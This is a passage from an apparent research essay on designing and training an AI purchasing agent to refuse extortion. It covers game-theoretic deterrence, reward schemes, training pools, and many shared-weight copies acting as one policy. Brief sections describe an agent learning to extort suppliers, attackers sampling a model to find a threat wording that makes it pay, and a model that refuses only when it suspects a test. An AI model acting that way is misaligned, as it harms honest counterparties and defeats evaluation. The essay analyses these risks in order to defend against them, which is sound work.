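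To estimate the charge, a developer could randomly assign some of the agent's accounts to pay and others to refuse, then count the threats each group receives. This works only if extortionists can tell the accounts apart. Otherwise a payment from one account leads to more threats against all of them, as may have happened with hostages of different nationalities. The developer also has to identify which payments went to extortionists, or the charge will discourage the agent from paying legitimate bills.

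A fixed penalty adds almost no noise to training, which is its main advantage over long trials. But an error in the estimated penalty pushes every update in the same direction, and more training episodes don't correct it.

### When deterrence takes months

Suppose that each episode lasts a day and that the threat rate takes 60 days, instead of one, to move halfway to its new level. Refusing then overtakes paying only on the 91st day. Even a long trial can favor paying if the developer discounts later rewards. If each day counts for 99% as much as the day before, refusing still scores better over an endless trial, but if each counts for only 96% as much, paying scores better.

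Slow deterrence affects each design differently.

| Design | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by trial | A trial shorter than 91 days includes the harm from refusing but too little of the benefit | Refusing overtakes paying when the developer evaluates both policies for longer |
| LOLA | The extortionist's next step is too small for the added term to outweigh the saving from paying | The updates hardly differ from a naive learner's |
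| Comparing deployed policies | Both versions still face the old threat rate, so paying 60% of the time loses 6 points and paying 40% loses 6.5 | The ranking reverses when each version stays in place for longer |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | The agent may mistake a slow extortionist for one who has stopped learning, and pay him | The agent refuses early in a trial, then gives in while threats continue |
| Charge for future threats | A 30-day follow-up catches only 29% of the extra threats, which reduces an 8-point charge to 2.3 | The estimated charge keeps rising as the follow-up lengthens |

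A developer can avoid the wait by simulating extortionists who adapt within a few episodes. The result then depends on a guess about how real extortionists behave. An agent with memory across episodes may also learn to expect threats to fade quickly, and start giving in when real ones persist.

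## Training against extortionists that adapt

A developer who trains the purchasing agent in simulation has to decide how many extortionists to include, which parts of the agent's record they see and how quickly they respond to it. At least some must adapt, but adaptive extortionists alone won't teach the agent to refuse.

Suppose every simulated extortionist adapts, so that the threat rate is $0.8q$ and an agent that never pays is never threatened. If the developer still uses per-episode reward, the average push towards paying is only 0.04 points per episode when the agent pays 1% of the time, but 2 points when it pays half the time. The agent ends up always paying, and the extortionists threaten it in 80% of episodes.

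### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Research on repeated games helps explain which side gives in when one or both of them learn. Christiano's manipulator extorts a learner without announcing a threat. Press and Dyson gave an exact form of this kind of extortion for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). In their main example, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

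Write $s_X$ for the extortionist's average score per round and $s_Y$ for the other player's. The extortionist picks a factor $\chi$ greater than 1 and can then enforce

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

whatever the other player does. Two players who always defect get 1 point each, so the extortionist takes $\chi$ times as much of the gain above that level.

The extortionist needs to remember only the previous round. For a factor of 3, he can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only he did, 7/26 after only the other player did, and 0 after both defected. The other player's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.91 points per round and the extortionist 3.73. If the other player always defected, both would get only 1 point per round.

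A learner that keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score therefore tends to give in. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against an extortionist with a factor of 5. All ten ended up giving him his maximum of 3.94 points per round and getting 1.59 themselves. A longer memory doesn't help, because for any strategy that uses one, some strategy with a memory as short as the extortionist's has the same effect on his score. The extortionist is limited because a very high factor leaves the other player barely more than 1 point, and so little reason to cooperate.

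Refusing makes sense for a player who thinks the extortionist might lower the extortion factor in response. If the extortionist has fixed his strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing gains nothing. People seem to respond to this difference. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against fixed computer strategies. When the sessions were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, more than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

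In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse the roles by fixing the target's strategy and letting the extortionist adapt. They identify "unbending" strategies, against which an extortionist earns less the more unfair his demand is. One such strategy, which follows from their formulas, always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 80% of the time after it alone defected, 30% of the time after the other player alone defected, and 20% of the time after mutual defection.

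Against this target, an extortionist with a factor of 3 earns 2.2 points per round, while one who settles for equal shares earns 3. A target who holds out gets 1.4 points per round if the extortionist persists and 3 if he settles, compared with 1.91 for giving in completely. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if at least about 32% of extortionists eventually settle.

### Two experiments with mixed pools

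Both sides may be learning during training. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes a pool of 4 learning-aware agents and 10 starting versions of a naive learner. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, mutual defection earned 0, and a lone defector earned 2 while the other player lost 1. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The naive learners saw only the current episode and updated after each one, while the learning-aware agents could see the whole trial so far and updated only after the trial ended.

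The learning-aware agent learned the extortion described earlier by training only against naive learners. It kept them cooperating early in the trial and exploited them towards the end. When learning-aware agents met only one another, they defected. In the mixed pool, learning-aware agents played naive learners in three-quarters of their trials and one another in the rest. They learned to cooperate with one another while still extorting the naive learners.

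The researchers attribute this to two pressures. Against naive learners, an agent earns more by coaxing its partner into cooperating, which moves it away from constant defection. Other learning-aware agents don't adjust within a trial as naive learners do, so extorting them works badly and cooperating works better. In a separate analysis, the researchers took two agents that had already learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

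The experiment also showed how a training method can undervalue deterrence. Each naive learner updated on 16 parallel games, so a single action had only a sixteenth of the usual influence on the update, but the update then changed the learner's play in all 16 games. The researchers' method adds up the effects across those games. By comparison, M-FOS gives the current episode 16 times too much weight, and agents trained with it in the same pool all ended up defecting.

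A developer could make this mistake with simulated extortionists. In the earlier trial example, one refusal by an agent that otherwise pays prevents 0.8 later threats, which saves 8 points. If an extortionist pools what he learns from 16 parallel series of episodes, the same refusal saves half a point in each. An update based only on the refusal's own series would then include a gain of half a point and a loss of 5 points from the refusal.

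*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trains agents without separate naive learners. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent cooperated according to five randomly drawn probabilities. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out during the game and adapt.

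Agents trained in this pool learned to cooperate with each other, across ten random seeds and with two different learning algorithms. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, the agents defected against each other. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed opponents but told the agent at the start of each game whether its opponent was fixed and, if so, what its five probabilities were. Variety among opponents was therefore not enough, and the agents also had to work out whom they were facing from their opponents' behaviour.

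The proposed explanation again depends on extortion. A partner can get an agent that adapts during a game to cooperate by rewarding it for cooperating, and when two agents do this to each other, both cooperate more. If opponents were labeled as learners or fixed, an agent could defect against every learner and adapt only to the fixed opponents.

In the frozen-partner test described earlier, the exploiter trained with A2C, a standard algorithm and the simpler of the two, averaged about 1.25 points per round, compared with 1 point for mutual cooperation. The exploiter trained with the other algorithm averaged about 0.9. Pairs of exploiters trained against each other moved towards cooperation, but some A2C pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

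### When only one side can threaten

Part of this applies to the purchasing agent. A developer who wants the agent to influence how extortionists behave, rather than the other way around, should update the agent less often than the extortionists and score it over a longer period.

The move from mutual extortion to cooperation probably doesn't carry over to threats. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player wants the other's cooperation and can withhold its own. In the threat model, a payment creates no gain for the two sides to share, and the target only wants the extortionist to leave it alone. If the target refuses and the extortionist carries out the attack, he loses 5 points, but the target has nothing to extort from him in return. The case is different when a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless a manufacturer pays a bribe, because the supplier also wants the manufacturer's orders.

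Press and Dyson note that a player who understands that the extortionist can change his strategy is, in effect, playing the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. As with a threat, refusing a low offer once it has been made leaves the responder worse off, but a responder known to refuse may receive fewer low offers.

### How refusal of low offers can spread

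In most experiments discussed in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), most proposers offered 40% to 50% of the sum, and about half of responders rejected offers below 30%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Evolutionary models suggest two ways such refusals could survive.

Low offers can become too rare to matter. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated large populations of proposers and responders dividing a pie of 40 units. Strategies that earned more became more common, but a small share of each population picked strategies at random. The usual offer settled at 7 units when this share was equal in both populations, at 9 when it was ten times larger among responders, and at 1, the lowest offer allowed, when it was a hundred times larger among proposers.

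The more often responders receive low offers, the more pressure they face to accept them. If few proposers make such offers, refusing barely lowers responders' payoffs, and random drift can keep enough refusers in the population to make low offers unprofitable. Proposers who experiment a lot keep making low offers, and each offer gives responders who accept it an advantage over those who refuse.

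The same applies to a threatened agent. If only 1% of episodes contain a threat, per-episode reward pushes the agent towards paying by an average of 0.05 points per episode. Other influences on its weights could easily outweigh that, but they might also push it towards paying. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that biased randomness is the main cause of Gale and colleagues' result. Responders who pick at random demand about half the pie on average, so the randomness itself raises demands. The results changed considerably when new strategies differed only slightly from existing ones. A language model trained to be accommodating in its other work might drift towards paying, so a developer shouldn't rely on drift to preserve refusal.

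The other explanation, reputation, gives refusers an advantage. Nowak and colleagues begin with a simplified game with only two possible offers, high and low. They compare players who offer little and accept anything, players who offer a lot and accept anything, and "fair" players who offer a lot and refuse low offers. If proposers know nothing about a responder's past, the players who offer little and accept anything take over.

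Nowak and colleagues then let generous proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and offer that person less. Even a slight chance of this lets fair players do better than players who offer a lot but accept anything, and fair players can take over if enough of them are present at the start. With occasional random changes in strategy, fairness wins in the long run. With full information, it wins from any mixed starting point, because the proposer now has to react to the responder.

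Reputation can work in these models because a player's strategy spreads according to its total payoff from many games. A refuser loses money in one game and recovers it in others. Scoring the purchasing agent over whole trials similarly counts both the loss and the recovery.

### A training population for the purchasing agent

These results suggest a pool like the following, with shares chosen for illustration.

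| Counterpart | Share of episodes | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive extortionists | 40% | The agent's earlier replies in the trial | Threaten as often as they expect payment, and always follow through |
| Committed extortionists | 10% | Nothing | Always threaten and always follow through |
| Bluffers | 10% | Nothing | Always threaten, but follow through one time in five |
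| Ordinary suppliers | 40% | The agent's orders and payments | Trade, bargain hard and give honest warnings |

If the extortionists demand 10 points and threaten 15 points of harm, an agent that always pays loses an average of 6 points per episode in this pool once they have adapted, while one that always refuses loses 1.8. The pool includes ordinary suppliers so that an agent that refuses everything loses business.

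**Who threatens.** Committed extortionists stop the agent from learning that every threat goes away after a refusal. But if they make more than two-thirds of the threats that an always-paying agent would receive, and all threats are real, paying becomes the better policy. The developer should also avoid choosing fixed extortionists completely at random, as was done in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. If their chance of following through averages one-half, an agent that refuses them loses only 7.5 points on average. This brings back the earlier problem that the agent refuses because threats are usually empty.

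The adaptive extortionists see the agent's replies from earlier episodes, but some should get this record late or with mistakes, as real extortionists would. The agent shouldn't see a label showing which kind of extortionist it faces. Such labels completely changed the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, and real extortionists won't have them.

The extortionists should revise their expectations after every episode, while the agent's weights should change only after a whole trial. Trials of 20 episodes, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, are a reasonable starting point if the simulated extortionists can be deterred within a few episodes. The developer can also reset the extortionists before each trial so that they expect payment again, much as the naive learners in that experiment restarted from their original weights.

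Resetting the extortionists' memory between trials ensures that the agent keeps getting threats to practise on. In the earlier trial example, where the threat rate starts at 90%, an agent that always refuses receives about 2.6 threats over ten episodes. If the extortionists remembered its record from previous trials, it would receive only one. Some extortionists should still start out expecting refusal, so that the agent also experiences the benefit of keeping a reputation it already has.

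A short program can adapt the extortion by setting how often to threaten based on how often the agent has paid, while a language model with fixed weights writes the messages. This takes less compute than training extortionists and avoids producing a model that is skilled at extortion, but the program is limited to tactics its programmer thought of.

### Why threats can return

When training succeeds, extortionists stop making most of their threats, which leaves few chances to see whether the agent still refuses. If 1% of episodes contain a threat, a batch of 1,000 episodes has about ten threats. An agent that had begun to give in 5% of the time would still refuse all ten in about 60% of such batches. Its average reward would also hardly change.

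A developer could also undo the refusal taught with long trials by returning to per-episode reward, which still favours paying by 0.5 points at $q = 0$ in the original threat model.

Even correct scoring can allow a partial relapse. Suppose a calculating extortionist threatens the agent in half of its episodes, but only when the agent's payment probability is above one-third. A prankster threatens it in another 1% of episodes whatever it does. An agent that always refuses loses 0.15 points per episode. One that pays slightly less than a third of the time loses about 0.13, because it sometimes pays the prankster and still deters the extortionist. Training rewards this small improvement, so the payment probability slowly rises. Once it passes one-third, the extortionist returns and the loss jumps to about 6.8 points. Training then pushes the agent back towards refusal, the extortionist's threats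 stop, and the cycle can begin again.

A similar cycle occurs in evolutionary simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that extortionists can help a large population move from selfish play to generous strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Players who cooperate unconditionally can then undermine the generous strategies, and selfish players return to exploit them.

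To catch a relapse early, the developer can regularly test the agent on threats, without training it on the results, and track its probability of paying instead of its reward. A slow rise in that probability between updates, followed by a burst of threats and a sharp fall, would indicate a cycle. A long stable period can be mistaken for success. In some of Gale and colleagues' simulations, the usual offer quickly reached 9 units and appeared to settle, but fell to 1 when they ran the simulation for longer.

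The mix of remaining threats can also make per-episode reward favour refusal. In the pool described above, an agent that refuses meets as many bluffers as committed extortionists, so it loses an average of 9 points per threat by refusing, compared with 10 if it paid. Refusal scores better as long as the agent pays less than one time in ten. Above that rate, it meets enough adaptive extortionists that paying scores better, and training then favours paying. The developer should therefore start with an agent that already refuses nearly every threat. This protection lasts in deployment only if real extortionists who ignore the agent's record bluff about as often as the simulated ones do.

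### When the agent learns to extort

Training an agent to influence extortionists can also teach it to exploit suppliers, as the ShapeLLM results suggested. The agent might punish suppliers for raising their prices and reward them for accepting bad terms.

Learning-aware agents showed a milder version of this in a game about picking apples beside a polluted river. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but each player wants the other to clean it. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the target for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to clean more and zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods, so influencing a partner doesn't always harm it.

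A developer can check whether the purchasing agent exploits ordinary suppliers by comparing what they earn from it with what they earn from an untrained version, and by searching the agent's messages for threats. Using the same weights for the agent and the extortionists would increase the risk of exploitation, since every successful threat would also train the agent to make threats.

Scoring agents by how far they beat their opponents would also be a mistake, because it would reward them for harming honest suppliers. It would teach refusal even if refusing deterred nobody, since a target that pays ends up 20 points behind the extortionist, while one that refuses and is attacked ends up only 10 behind. Hilbe and colleagues found something similar in very small populations, where extortion does well because outscoring the few other players matters more than earning a lot.

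### When refusal fits only the training opponents

An agent may learn to refuse the simulated extortionists without learning to refuse extortion. It might, for example, recognise their wording or the timing of their demands. Real extortionists would have good reason to write differently. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) similarly argues that the advantage players gain by recognising their opponents' strategies is "bound to be short-lived" because opposing strategies evolve to counteract the recognition.

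In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, one exploiter may have been fitted too closely to a single opponent. The A2C exploiter that averaged 1.25 points played irregularly, and the researchers suspect it had found a complicated strategy suited to its particular frozen partner. The exploiter trained with the other algorithm earned less, but its extortion looked more regular.

A developer can detect this problem by training several sets of extortionists separately and pairing the agent with a set it has never met. If the agent refuses its usual opponents but gives in to the new ones, the training pool is too narrow. The developer should vary the demands and harms as well as the wording, because the stakes can change which strategies succeed. Chen and Fu show that an extortionist in the prisoner's dilemma can even score lower than his target if the two players get less in total when only one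 cooperates than when both defect. An agent trained only on demands of 10 points and harms of 15 may have learned a rule that works only for those numbers.

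## Many copies of one model as a single public policy

A developer would probably sell the purchasing agent to many manufacturers, and every copy would run on the same weights. An extortionist who gets money out of one copy therefore learns something about all the others, whereas a human buyer who gives in reveals much less about buyers at other companies.

Extortionists with access to the model can also practise by sending it an invented threat, noting the reply, changing the wording and trying again. Bell and colleagues point out that outsiders can always estimate a model's action probabilities by sampling, even if nobody can read the exact values from its code. If the model pays one threat in a hundred, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one payment.

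A company that runs the model on its own servers might notice somebody sending hundreds of threats and close the account. If it has published the weights, however, extortionists can run the tests on their own computers, where the company can't see them.

### The timid self-driving car

Bell and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving seems to work better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys.

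Suppose many cars of this type are on the road, all driving carefully. People read about them or meet them in traffic, learn that they rarely take risks, and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way.

Randomising the driving style didn't prevent the mistake, because other drivers' expectations stayed the same across the careful and aggressive days of the experiment but changed once thousands of careful cars were sold. A developer could make the same mistake by letting each purchasing agent choose at random between paying and refusing. If extortionists couldn't tell the copies apart, the copies that paid would lose less than those that refused, and the developer might conclude that they should all pay.

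Like Schelling's party that commits first, the car company decides how its cars drive, and other people adapt. But Bell and colleagues caution that people may not adapt rationally. Drivers reason poorly about rare events such as crashes and rely on a simplified idea of how the cars behave. Extortionists might likewise judge a model by one widely shared transcript.

### Why a thousand copies all learn to pay

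Suppose that 1,000 copies of the agent work for 1,000 manufacturers. Extortionists can't tell them apart, so the threat rate depends on the average payment probability across all of them. Copies that always pay lose 9 points each per episode, given the threat model's adaptive extortionists, a demand of 10 points and a harm of 15.

One copy now switches to refusing. It receives threats in 90% of episodes and loses 5 more points each time, so it loses an average of 4.5 more points per episode. The average payment probability falls by 0.001, which lowers the threat rate by 0.0008. Each copy therefore loses 0.008 fewer points per episode, a total of 8 points across all 1,000 copies. The group gains 3.5 points overall, but the copy that refused is worse off.

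The opposite happens when every copy refuses and one starts to pay.

| Change per episode | One of 1,000 payers starts refusing | One of 1,000 refusers starts paying |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on that copy | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Threat rate for every copy | −0.0008 | +0.0008 |
| Effect of the changed threat rate on all copies | +8 | −12 |
| Total for the group | +3.5 | −11.5 |

If training scores each copy alone, a copy's reward includes the direct effect of its choice but only a thousandth of the effect on the group, so training favours paying in both cases.

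The copies share their weights, so no copy can change its policy alone. The usual training update does not account for this, because it compares individual replies. It therefore makes giving in more likely, and it applies that change to every copy at once. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does the same, because its "group" is a set of replies to the same prompt, each scored relative to the others.

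Copies can gain by refusing if enough of them switch together. If 375 of the 1,000 copies switch, the threat rate falls to 60% and each refuser loses 9 points, the same as before. If more than 375 switch, each refuser comes out ahead. But with 375 refusers, the copies that still pay lose only 6 points, so each refuser would do better by going back to paying.

### Scoring the whole group

The developer can give every copy the group's total reward instead of its own. A refusal then gets credit for the threats it prevents against other copies, but only if the simulated extortionists react to it before scoring ends. Group reward can be combined with scoring by trial, so that the total covers many copies over the same period as well as each copy's episodes over time.

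Group reward makes it much harder to see what any one copy contributed. If luck in purchasing gives each episode's score a standard deviation of 20 points, as before, the total for 1,000 copies has a standard deviation of about 632. One refusal improves that total by 3.5 points. To detect the difference reliably, the developer would need about 260,000 runs of the whole group with the refusal and as many without it. Refusing lowers the copy's own score by 4.5 points, which the developer could detect after about 160 episodes of each kind, so the misleading result that refusing hurts is far easier to learn than the correct one.

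Because the copies share their weights, however, the developer can change all of them together and compare the totals, without working out how much each copy contributed. A group that pays 40% of the time loses 1,500 fewer points per episode than one that pays 60%, a difference of more than twice the standard deviation of the total. This is the earlier comparison of deployed policies, except that the data come from 1,000 copies at once.

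Bell and colleagues mention research on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of actions. Such a learner settles on the policy with the highest expected reward among those it considers. They also mention newer methods that predict a policy's reward from the policy itself. These methods would in principle avoid the problems they found, but they don't yet know how practical this is.

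The other difficulty is free-riding. When every copy receives the same score, a copy that orders the wrong parts gets as much credit as the 999 that ordered the right ones. A developer might try to fix this by mixing each copy's own reward with the group's average. But in the case where one payer starts refusing, that copy's own reward falls by 4.5 points, while the group's average rises by only 0.0035. The average would need more than 99.9% of the weight for the mixed score to favour refusal.

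Adding the other copies' rewards to a copy's own works better than averaging them. The mixed score favours refusal as long as it gives each point the others save at least 57% of the weight of the copy's own points. But the sum brings back the noise from 999 other purchasing days.

In simulation, the developer can remove most of that noise by running the same group twice with the same random events, changing only one copy's reply to a threat. The luck in purchasing then cancels out, so most of the difference between the two runs comes from the reply. The developer could use this difference to score replies to threats, and score ordinary purchasing separately for each copy.

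### What developers tell their models

Some developers already ask their models to think about replies this way. Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave in *Claude's Constitution*, which advises Claude to treat its responses as policies because many people with different aims send it similar messages. Claude should consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best overall.

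That advice mainly concerns requests for help that somebody could misuse. Applied to threats, it could still lead a model to give in. If the model imagines everyone who might send a particular threat and treats that group as fixed, giving in looks better than refusing. To see the benefit of refusing, the model also has to consider how its policy would change the number of people who send threats.

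*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, raises this issue for users who say they are nurses. If the claim gets them the answer they want, other people will find out and make the same claim. The commentary recommends a way of deciding that "works even if users largely know what it is." A policy of refusing threats meets that standard in the threat model because it works better when more extortionists know about it.

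OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and revised it in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks models in the current version to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. When a model pays an extortionist, further threats against other customers are arguably a foreseeable consequence, which the model would miss if it considered only the customer it was serving.

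### When being predictable helps the target

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can run a copy of another before deciding what to do. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble might have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take everything. Alice expects this, so she leaves her money in the bank.

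Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to test the system, and that it can't react to being tested. This makes a better equilibrium possible, in which Bobble cheats only 7% of the time. Alice tests the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains an average of $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. A supplier deciding whether to deliver parts on credit is in much the same position as Alice, so the purchasing agent might get better terms if suppliers could check that it pays its bills.

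Threats are closer to another of the paper's examples, the Commitment Game, in which testing benefits only the player who is tested. One of her options is better for her whatever the other player does, just as paying is better for a target once a threat has arrived. The other player expects her to take that option and responds in a way that gives him 2 points and her 1. If he always tests her first, she can gain by settling on her other option, because his best response to it gives her 2 points and him 1.

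A target that refuses threats gains from testing in the same way, but only if extortionists test it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomises remains an equilibrium when testing is possible but costs something. In one such equilibrium of the threat model, extortionists always threaten and the target always pays. Extortionists who are sure of being paid have no reason to spend money on a test, so they wouldn't notice that a new version of the agent refuses until they had threatened it.

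The equilibrium disappears if the extortionist would benefit from testing even without using the result, because it then always tests, and the target in effect moves first. A developer could come close to this by regularly testing the agent and publishing the results, which would let extortionists learn without effort how likely the agent is to pay.

### When being predictable helps the extortionist

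Testing helps extortionists if the agent gives in to some threats and not others, but not if it refuses them all. A target that gave in three times in ten was safe from the single calculating extortionist described earlier. But suppose its answer depends on how he words the threat. He can test different wordings until he finds one that works, then use it against every copy. The target now loses 10 points per encounter instead of nothing.

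Some suppliers want to test the purchasing agent for another reason, to find the highest price it would accept. A supplier who could run the agent privately could find that price and ask for exactly that. Haggling is close to zero-sum once both sides have decided to trade, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues show that in zero-sum games, only the player doing the testing benefits. The developer of an agent that refuses threats might therefore want to publish the agent's refusal rate but keep its weights secret.

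An extortionist can also gain from being predictable. If he uses his own AI agent and the target can test it, he moves first. If testing shows that the agent attacks everyone who refuses, the target does better by paying.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who runs a test always makes the best response to the result, and so never carries out a threat that would leave him worse off. Their results therefore don't cover an extortionist who learns that the target will refuse and attacks anyway to protect his reputation.

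The results also depend on the tested copy behaving as the deployed one would. A model that refused only when it suspected a test would seem safe until somebody sent it a real threat. Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation.

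### When the copies differ

Copies with the same weights can behave differently because their owners give them different instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished root rules, which apply to every instance of a model, from defaults that developers or users can override. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the current version.

If refusing threats were only a default, a manufacturer would have a reason to override it. Suppose 30% of manufacturers instruct their copies to pay and extortionists can't tell which ones. Copies then receive threats in 34% of episodes. Those that refuse lose 5.1 points per episode and those that pay lose 3.4, whereas every copy would lose 1.5 if they all refused. Once extortionists can tell the manufacturers apart, the copies that pay no longer benefit from the other copies' refusals. They receive threats in 90% of episodes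 and lose 9 points per episode, while the copies that refuse lose 1.5.

The developer could make paying less tempting by spreading the losses from attacks across all manufacturers. If every copy refuses, a fee of 1.5 points per episode from each manufacturer would cover the damage to the few that extortionists attack. Manufacturers would then have less reason to override the policy, but they might also take less care to protect their systems.

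Memory creates unintended differences between copies of a model. According to Newsroom America, the revised Model Spec explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A purchasing agent whose notes describe its owner's distress after an earlier outage might pay when a fresh copy, without those notes, would refuse. An extortionist who tested only fresh copies would underestimate how often the agent pays, but one who had read the owner's complaints online might estimate it correctly.

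Updates can also erase a reputation. In the earlier reputation model, a target with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stubborn suffered at most 17 attacks before extortionists gave up. A single target could lose 255 points to those attacks, but if 1,000 copies share the reputation, each copy loses an average of about a quarter of a point. If extortionists treat every new version as an unknown, however, the count starts again with each update. Monthly updates could bring up to 204 attacks a year, or a loss of about 3 points per copy, which is still less than a copy would lose by paying once.

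This limit holds only if attacks come one at a time and everyone hears about each refusal before the next threat. If several hundred extortionists all threatened the new version on the day of its release, they could attack several hundred manufacturers before any extortionist learned that it refuses.

Finally, an extortionist may not know which model he is dealing with. Suppose the developer's copies do a fifth of the purchasing in their industry, every other agent pays, and extortionists can't tell them apart. If all the copies switch to refusing, the threat rate falls only from 90% to 74%, and each copy loses an average of 11.1 points per episode instead of 9. Even training that correctly scores the copies as a group would then teach them to pay. Refusing is better for the group only if the copies make up more than 37.5% of the agents that extortionists might be dealing with.

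A developer with a smaller share could have each copy of its model identify itself in its messages, in a form that other agents can't easily imitate. Extortionists could then judge the model by its own record. If they do, the model's threat rate falls to 10% and its loss to 1.5 points, even though every other agent in the industry still gives in.

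## Rewarding or instructing refusal directly

In the designs described so far, the agent has to learn from its own results that refusing threats works better than giving in. A developer who already knows this can instead reward the agent for refusing, train it on examples of refusals, or write a rule into its instructions. The agent then doesn't need long trials or adaptive extortionists to learn the policy, but it also adopts any mistake in the policy the developer chose.

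### Scoring the reply instead of the outcome

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that choose whichever action they expect an overseer to score highest. The overseer might be a person or a program that computes rewards. The agent uses one decision theory to pursue a high score, and the overseer uses another to work out the score. Which of the two governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at when scoring.

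Oesterheld illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 90% of the time. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. If the overseer bases the score on how much money the agent has afterwards, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory, whichever theory the overseer prefers. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, and a follower of EDT takes only the closed one.

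Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and scores only the choice. An overseer who follows EDT expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so they score taking one box higher. Even an agent that follows CDT will take one box, because its choice directly causes the score. An overseer who follows CDT scores taking both boxes higher, so agents that follow either CDT or EDT will take both.

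Per-episode reward based on losses resembles the first case, since the developer's belief that refusal is the better policy does not affect the score. The second case arises when a judge reads the agent's reply and scores it before anyone knows whether an attack will follow. Oesterheld recommends this timing to anyone who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail. But the scores are less accurate, which may slow learning.

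The judge must also compare whole policies or apply a rule, rather than score each reply by its consequences after the threat arrives. In Mechanical Blackmail, CDT and EDT both recommend paying once the letter has arrived. In the threat model, a judge who estimates the manufacturer's loss from each reply would give paying −10 and refusing −15, which teaches the agent to pay just as real losses would. Oesterheld describes applying a rule as rewarding an action "deontologically", meaning regardless of its consequences, though his analysis doesn't cover it.

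Suppose the judge gives −1 to any reply that pays an extortionist and 0 to every other reply. In a GRPO group with 8 payments and 8 refusals, each refusal has an advantage of +0.5 and each payment −0.5, so the agent can learn to refuse from single episodes. Rare payments also no longer weaken the agent's tendency to refuse, because in a group with 15 refusals and one payment, the payment's advantage is about −0.94.

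If the score also includes damage from attacks, the penalty has to exceed the saving from paying, which is 5 points in the threat model and $9,000 for the purchasing agent. Leaving the damage out avoids this, but the agent then gains nothing by limiting the damage, for example by moving the ordering system to another server, unless the judge credits that separately.

### A rule without exceptions

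The simplest rule is never to pay an extortionist. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for training AI systems to obey some rules no matter what they might gain by breaking them. In his formal version, an agent ranks actions by how well they respect its duties and considers other benefits only to break ties.

Training such an agent means punishing the forbidden act "even when it works". Barrington's example is a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training would reward the agent each time a patient recovered, while Barrington would punish every prescription. The purchasing agent would lose points for paying an extortionist even if the payment cost little and prevented an attack.

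He also suggests a system with two modules, a maximizer that looks for high-reward actions and a vetoer that blocks unacceptable ones. The maximizer can act only through the vetoer, so it learns to stop proposing actions the vetoer would block. In the purchasing agent, the vetoer could check every outgoing payment.

One of Barrington's arguments for a flat ban applies poorly to threats. He reasons that if an AI system wants to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that its makers want the killing, so a flat ban should improve its behaviour. But a manufacturer might sensibly want to pay $1,000 to someone holding an employee hostage. In the threat model, always refusing does better than always giving in only when the harm is below 90 points, or nine times the demand.

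### Exceptions for grave harm

A developer could therefore tell the agent to refuse unless the threatened harm is very large. Suppose one episode in a hundred brings a committed extortionist who demands 10 points and threatens 500. An agent that always refuses loses an extra 5 points per episode on average, while one that pays when the threatened harm exceeds 100 points loses an extra 0.1.

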